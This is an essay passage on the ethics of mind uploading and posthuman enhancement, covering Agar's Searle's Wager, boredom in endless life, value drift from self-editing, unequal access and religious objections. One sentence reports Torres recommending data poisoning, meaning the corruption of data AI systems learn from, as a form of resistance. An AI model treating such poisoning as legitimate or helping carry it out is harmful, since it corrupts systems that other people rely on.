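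Bostrom also argues that people want long lives more than they admit. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said it would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol to get there. In another study, 40.8% of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 wouldn't give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health. He thinks people who have a capacity are the best judges of whether more of it is worth having. Gifted musicians, for example, tend to work harder at music than people with no ear for it. He concedes that this may partly be because people who already loved music became good at it.

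This is reasonable evidence about the next step, but much weaker about the hundredth. Bostrom's other argument doesn't depend on steps. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley, and says the country outside is so large that it likely contains something valuable. It probably does, but it also contains many terrible lives, and Ada needs to know how reliably she could reach a good one.

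None of this requires a computer, since a biological woman of 170 in perfect health would already qualify. But digital people might also survive disasters that kill bodies. In his dialogue with mishka, Helm-Burger fears that AI will make engineered pandemics more likely, but a pathogen couldn't infect an upload. If Ada had copies at three sites, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be one in a million. The chances wouldn't really be independent, because a war, a flaw in shared software or a hostile superintelligence could affect every site. A pandemic that killed the technicians would also eventually stop the power.

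### What Ada might stop wanting

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011) that people who gain greater powers could lose things they now care about most, because many human desires may depend on our present level of intelligence. A vastly cleverer Ada could protect her sister better, but she might no longer want to. Agar suspects that most parents would find the prospect of not caring about their children as chilling as that of being unable to protect them.

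In response to a related worry, Bostrom says that people who learn to love Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. He adds that an enhanced person could keep most of her commitments, and more reliably, and that needing sleep now is no reason to avoid becoming someone who doesn't need it. But Ada's love for her sister is different from her need for sleep, because she doesn't want to lose that love, even painlessly. Bostrom accepts that some people have such commitments, and that becoming posthuman could be bad for them if it meant breaking those commitments.

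Much depends, then, on how the change happens. Bostrom lists conditions under which it is most likely to preserve what matters to a person. New abilities should add to the person's old ones, which she should keep and still be able to use. The change should be gradual, and she should choose each step freely and competently. She should keep her memories, her relationships and many of her basic desires, and be able to see the change as part of her life story. A linked mind could perhaps meet these conditions, but a fused mind whose partner supplies nearly all the processing probably couldn't, unless engineers took great care to protect the person's desires.

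### Would it get boring?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an endless life would go wrong even for someone who lost nothing. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" discusses a play by Karel Čapek in which an elixir has kept a woman named Elina Makropulos at age 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and eventually refuses another dose and dies.

Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. Some apply only if a person is going to be alive anyway, such as wanting to be free of toothache. Others, which he called categorical desires, give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. He thought endless life posed a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, she eventually runs out of experiences that could mean anything to someone like her. If it keeps changing, the later life may no longer serve any of the desires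 that made her want to go on.

John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that Williams had overlooked pleasures that people can repeat. Some pleasures are self-exhausting. Someone might climb a mountain once to prove that she can, and have no wish to do it again. But people return to good meals, music, sex and prayer throughout their lives, and these don't wear out if enough time passes between them. Fischer also thought that an endless life could contain plenty of boredom and still be worth living, as an ordinary life can.

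Fischer has the stronger argument for any lifespan that Ada could sensibly plan for, but he is less convincing about eternity, where even well-spaced pleasures recur without limit. Bostrom agrees that a very long life would need continued mental growth to avoid repeating itself, which leads back to the second half of Williams's dilemma. He also points out that someone who is able to live a very long life can choose to stop, though a hosted mind can do so only if its host allows it.

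Running fast would bring the problem forward. At 1,000 times normal speed, an upload would live through Elina's 342 years in about four months.

### Editing the person who chooses

Unlike Elina, an upload could also switch off its own boredom. Ada might then spend a century contentedly sorting pebbles, but that isn't why she originally wanted to live longer.

A person could make such a change gradually. Helm-Burger compares self-editing to the "murder-Gandhi" thought experiment, in which someone offers the pacifist Gandhi money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to kill. He accepts because the money would do a lot of good. When he considers a second pill, he already minds killing a little less, and this continues with each pill until he kills without regret.

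Suppose Ada will accept any useful edit that leaves her caring at least 95% as much about her sister as she did just before it. If every edit takes the full 5%, less than half of her original concern remains after 14 edits, and less than a tenth after 45. The first Ada would have refused a single edit that removed this much concern. Yet a version of Ada approved every step without being deceived, and the last version is glad it happened.

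Bostrom's condition that the person should choose each step freely and competently doesn't prevent this. The edits violate his condition that she keep her basic desires, but comparing each version only with the one before doesn't reveal the violation. Ada could compare the result of every proposed edit with her original self. If she refused to let her concern fall below 80% of its original level, she could accept four of these edits and would have to reject the fifth. Later versions of her would care less about this rule, so it would need protection from them. The trustee or saved earlier version that guarded her right to leave the host could also guard the rule.

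A fixed standard also has a drawback, because Ada at six would have vetoed many of the tastes and interests she has at forty. Bostrom uses growing up as his main example of a radical change that nobody regards as a misfortune. A child grows into an adult with aims she would once have rejected, but mostly because she has learned things and met people. An edit can produce the new aims without the learning. A sensible rule might therefore let Ada change her mind through argument and experience, but subject direct changes to her motives to much closer scrutiny. That distinction would still be hard to draw if a superintelligence were supplying the arguments.

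### Choosing what nobody can imagine

If the chooser changes this much, it is unclear whose opinion should count. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone who could become a vampire. All her friends have done it, and they say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand what it is like. She can't work out how good it would be for her, because she can't know what it is like until she does it, and doing it will change what she values. Paul thinks some ordinary choices, such as whether to have a first child, are like this too.

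Transhumanists accept that we may be unable to picture posthuman life. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom compares us to chimpanzees, who can't picture human life, and to children, who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. He takes this as a reason to expect goods we haven't discovered. Paul's argument shows that it is also a reason to doubt any estimate of how much those goods are worth.

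Ada would have reason to doubt the testimony of people who had already uploaded. Testimony can correct outsiders who are badly wrong about what a life is like. Bostrom notes that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, while most people who have it find their lives worth living. But people with paraplegia are plainly conscious, and nobody has edited their motives to make them content. An upload would praise its new life whether or not it experienced anything, and so would one whose host had removed its regrets.

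Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. Wanting to discover this can be a good reason to have a child. It is a better reason to become a linked mind than a fused one, because someone who hates being linked can disconnect and still be fairly recognisable as the person they were before.

### Agar's wager

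Agar's other argument starts from the chance that the upload isn't Ada at all. He calls it Searle's Wager, after Searle's view that running a program can't produce conscious thought, and models it on Pascal's argument for believing in God. If Searle is wrong, someone who uploads gets a longer and cleverer life, but if he is right, she has killed herself and left a machine in her place. Someone who refuses stays alive either way, and can still have any enhancements that leave her brain intact. The exact odds didn't matter to Pascal because the reward in his argument is infinite, but the rewards of uploading are finite, so Agar has to estimate the risk. He suggests that even someone who is 80% confident that computers can think should refuse.

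The expected loss is the chance that the upload isn't her, multiplied by the years she gives up. A healthy woman of 40 might have 45 years left:

0.2 × 45 = 9 years.

Someone with six months to live loses about five weeks at the same odds. Counting only years of life, uploading breaks even if the uploaded life lasts as long as the years given up divided by the chance of success.

| Chance the upload isn't you | Healthy at 40, 45 years left | Dying, 6 months left | Healthy, with medicine that gives 1,000 years |
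|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Loses 9 years; needs 56 | Loses 5 weeks; needs 7.5 months | Loses 200 years; needs 1,250 |
| 50% | Loses 22.5 years; needs 90 | Loses 3 months; needs 1 year | Loses 500 years; needs 2,000 |
| 95% | Loses 43 years; needs 900 | Loses nearly 6 months; needs 10 years | Loses 950 years; needs 20,000 |

A dying patient has little to lose by uploading, even if the procedure will almost certainly fail. Agar accepts this exception but expects it to be rare. He thinks that before anyone can upload a mind, medicine will probably reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. Candidates for uploading would then have many years of life to lose.

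The table's figures for the healthy 40-year-old are a problem for Agar, because an 80% chance of 1,000 years is worth 800 expected years, far more than 45. He answers that extra benefits count for less and less. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. Similarly, a healthy person who can already live for centuries and learn languages easily may not get much more satisfaction from being a million times cleverer.

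At a 20% risk, though, refusing is right only if the uploaded life would be worth less than 1.25 times the life she already expects. That is plausible for someone with a thousand healthy years ahead of her, but much less plausible for someone who will otherwise die at 85.

On the other hand, 20% is probably too low, because it covers only the question of whether machines can think. Suppose Ada also gives a 60% chance that a conscious upload would be her and a 90% chance that the engineers did their job properly. Her chance of surviving is

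0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 43%,

and the uploaded life now has to be worth about 2.3 times the other one. Agar also suggests that the reward might increase the risk. The fastest things a brain does, such as working out where a ball will land, are unconscious, so thoughts that ran a million times faster might be unconscious too. This seems doubtful if every process speeds up together, but nobody can rule it out.

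In *Searle's Wager*, Neil Levy objects that "avoid anything that might entail death" is useless advice, since too many actions fall under it. He also thinks the risk is lower than Agar supposes. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies notes that Levy takes no position on whether uploading would be rational. Levy is right about the principle on its own, which would forbid crossing the road. His objection is weaker when the wager includes probabilities, because crossing the road carries far less than a 20% risk.

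A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Agar's paper, also headed *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, thinks it is confused to assign a probability to whether someone "really" goes on. Parfit's view of survival supports the commenter, and on that view the 20% should cover only the chance that nobody is conscious or that the copy is bad. The same discussion mentions an outcome missing from Agar's table, that a sadist might copy the upload and torture it. If a year of torment cancels out a year of happiness, a 1% chance of 10,000 such years cancels out 100 expected years of happiness. An 80% chance of a good century provides only 80, even for the dying patient.

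### Waiting, or keeping the original

The healthy woman doesn't have to decide at 40. If she waits until 84, she gives up about one year instead of 45, and her expected loss falls from 9 years to about ten weeks. The danger is that a sudden death or dementia could destroy her brain first. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and that the upload would live for *U* years:

- Upload at 40: 0.8*U*
- Wait until 84: 44 + 0.9 × 0.8*U* = 44 + 0.72*U*

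Waiting is better unless the upload would live for more than 550 years. This ignores the ordinary years she would lose if she died early. If four decades of research also cut the chance of failure from 20% to 10%, the second line becomes 44 + 0.81*U*, and waiting is better however long the upload lives. Research could well make the engineering more reliable, but it might do nothing to settle whether uploads are conscious.

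If a scan could leave her brain intact, she would risk none of her own years. But she might also gain nothing, because on most views she would still grow old and die while someone else enjoyed the upgrade. She could store the scan and have it run only after her death, as a backup without the memories she formed after the scan. If she ran it straight away, she would be responsible for another person who had her memories and could suffer. Agar objects on social grounds to keeping both the original and the copy, because the copies might soon be far more powerful than the people who made them.

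### Who could get in?

Torres expects the digital afterlife to be closed to "the 99.9 percent" because the billionaires who want it don't intend to share it. In Torres's account, the rich become a separate species, while everyone else becomes economically and politically obsolete, and therefore disposable. Torres quotes Kurzweil's remark that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

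Torres's claim about access holds even if the billionaires aren't selfish. At the earlier estimate of 4.5 megawatts per emulation, running eight billion people would take about 36,000 terawatts, roughly 10,000 times the world's present electricity supply, so at first very few people could be uploaded. The price might then fall, as it has for telephones and genome sequencing, but by then the early uploads would have had years to gather wealth and write the rules.

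The claim about displacement is less certain. People can be economically useless and still be safe, as many pensioners are, if they have votes, property and relatives with power. Torres is right that these protections could weaken if most wealth and decisions moved to beings who no longer needed food or farmland. Torres recommends boycotts, protests, regulation and even data poisoning, which means corrupting the data AI systems learn from. Preventing digital posthumans entirely would also deny the procedure to the dying patient in the table, who has the best reason to want it.

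### Religious and humanist criticism

Some critics would object even if uploading were free for everyone. In *AI and the Afterlife*, a report for the British Christian think tank Theos, Mladin (2024) argues that the body is part of the person. He cites work on how bodily experience shapes thought, and the physicist Michio Kaku's worry that a mind without a body might go mad like a prisoner in solitary confinement. Bostrom has answered that an upload could have a simulated body with the same sensations. This would help with the isolation but not with Mladin's main objection, because he thinks contempt for the body is contempt for ordinary human life.

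Bostrom observes that many religious people already look forward to a radical transformation after death. Mladin agrees that Christians and transhumanists both hope for release from the present human condition. But he thinks Christians hope to receive a renewed body as a gift from God, while transhumanists treat the body as a project to finish. He also thinks they hope for different things, because eternal life is a better kind of existence and not just a very long one.

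The Vatican took up the subject twice in 2026. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) focuses on the challenges of transhumanism and posthumanism, and Mares (2026) reports its warning that total trust in technology could replace the living God with a "virtual God". Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), in May. Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical* quotes his criticism of a culture that tempts a person to see himself "as a project to be optimized". Leo says human dignity is a gift from God that doesn't depend on ability. The Gibraltar Chronicle's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical Magnifica Humanitas* reads the letter as condemning both transhumanism and posthumanism. Angelus News' *In Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas, humanity is valued by embracing death* emphasises the encyclical's view that limits and dependence help people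 flourish by leading them to need one another.

Someone who doesn't believe in God can accept this last point. Bostrom replies that posthumans could be vulnerable, dependent and limited too. A hosted mind certainly would be, since it would depend on its host for every thought, but that is closer to a prisoner's dependence than to a friend's. The claim that dignity doesn't depend on ability would also protect people who decline enhancement, and perhaps Ada after she is enhanced, though its religious defenders may not intend this.

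### The people who decline

Many people would probably decline. In a 2023 British poll that Mladin reports, 67% of respondents disagreed that they would like to create a digital version of themselves to live on after their death. The question wasn't about a conscious upload, and opinions might change if a good one existed.

The usual transhumanist answer is that nobody has to join. Bostrom (2005), in *In defense of posthuman dignity*, writes that transhumanists want enhancements to be widely available and individuals to decide which to use on themselves. His case for posthuman life doesn't require everyone to become posthuman, and he allows that doing so could be bad for some people. This appeal to individual choice is a good reply to critics who would forbid uploading because they dislike it, but it is weaker where one person's choice changes another's options, as when employers come to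 expect enhanced staff. Bostrom also says that transhumanists would normally let parents choose enhancements for their children-to-be. Extending that right to uploading would let parents commit a child to it before she could understand the risk.

The two groups would then have to live together. James Hughes, a transhumanist, proposes that democracies treat all persons as equals, however much their abilities differ. Francis Fukuyama doubts that political equality could survive if technology made people very unequal. Agar thinks Hughes's arrangement might work if the gap in abilities stayed moderate and steady, but not if it kept growing. If the uploads' abilities doubled every year and everyone else's stayed the same, the uploads would be about 1,000 times as capable after ten years. By then, the laws both groups had agreed to at the start would depend almost entirely on the uploads' willingness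 to keep them.

Besides the right to refuse, people who declined would therefore need land and energy that uploads couldn't outbid them for, a share of political power that didn't shrink as the number of copies grew, and a ban on scanning anyone without consent. They would have to secure these early, while the uploads still needed their agreement. Even then, laws couldn't protect them from some losses. Bostrom imagines a Mr Bloggs whose wife dearly wants him to stay human. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might be bad for Mr Bloggs because he is so committed to her. If Mr Bloggs went ahead anyway, his wife would lose him even though she kept all her rights.
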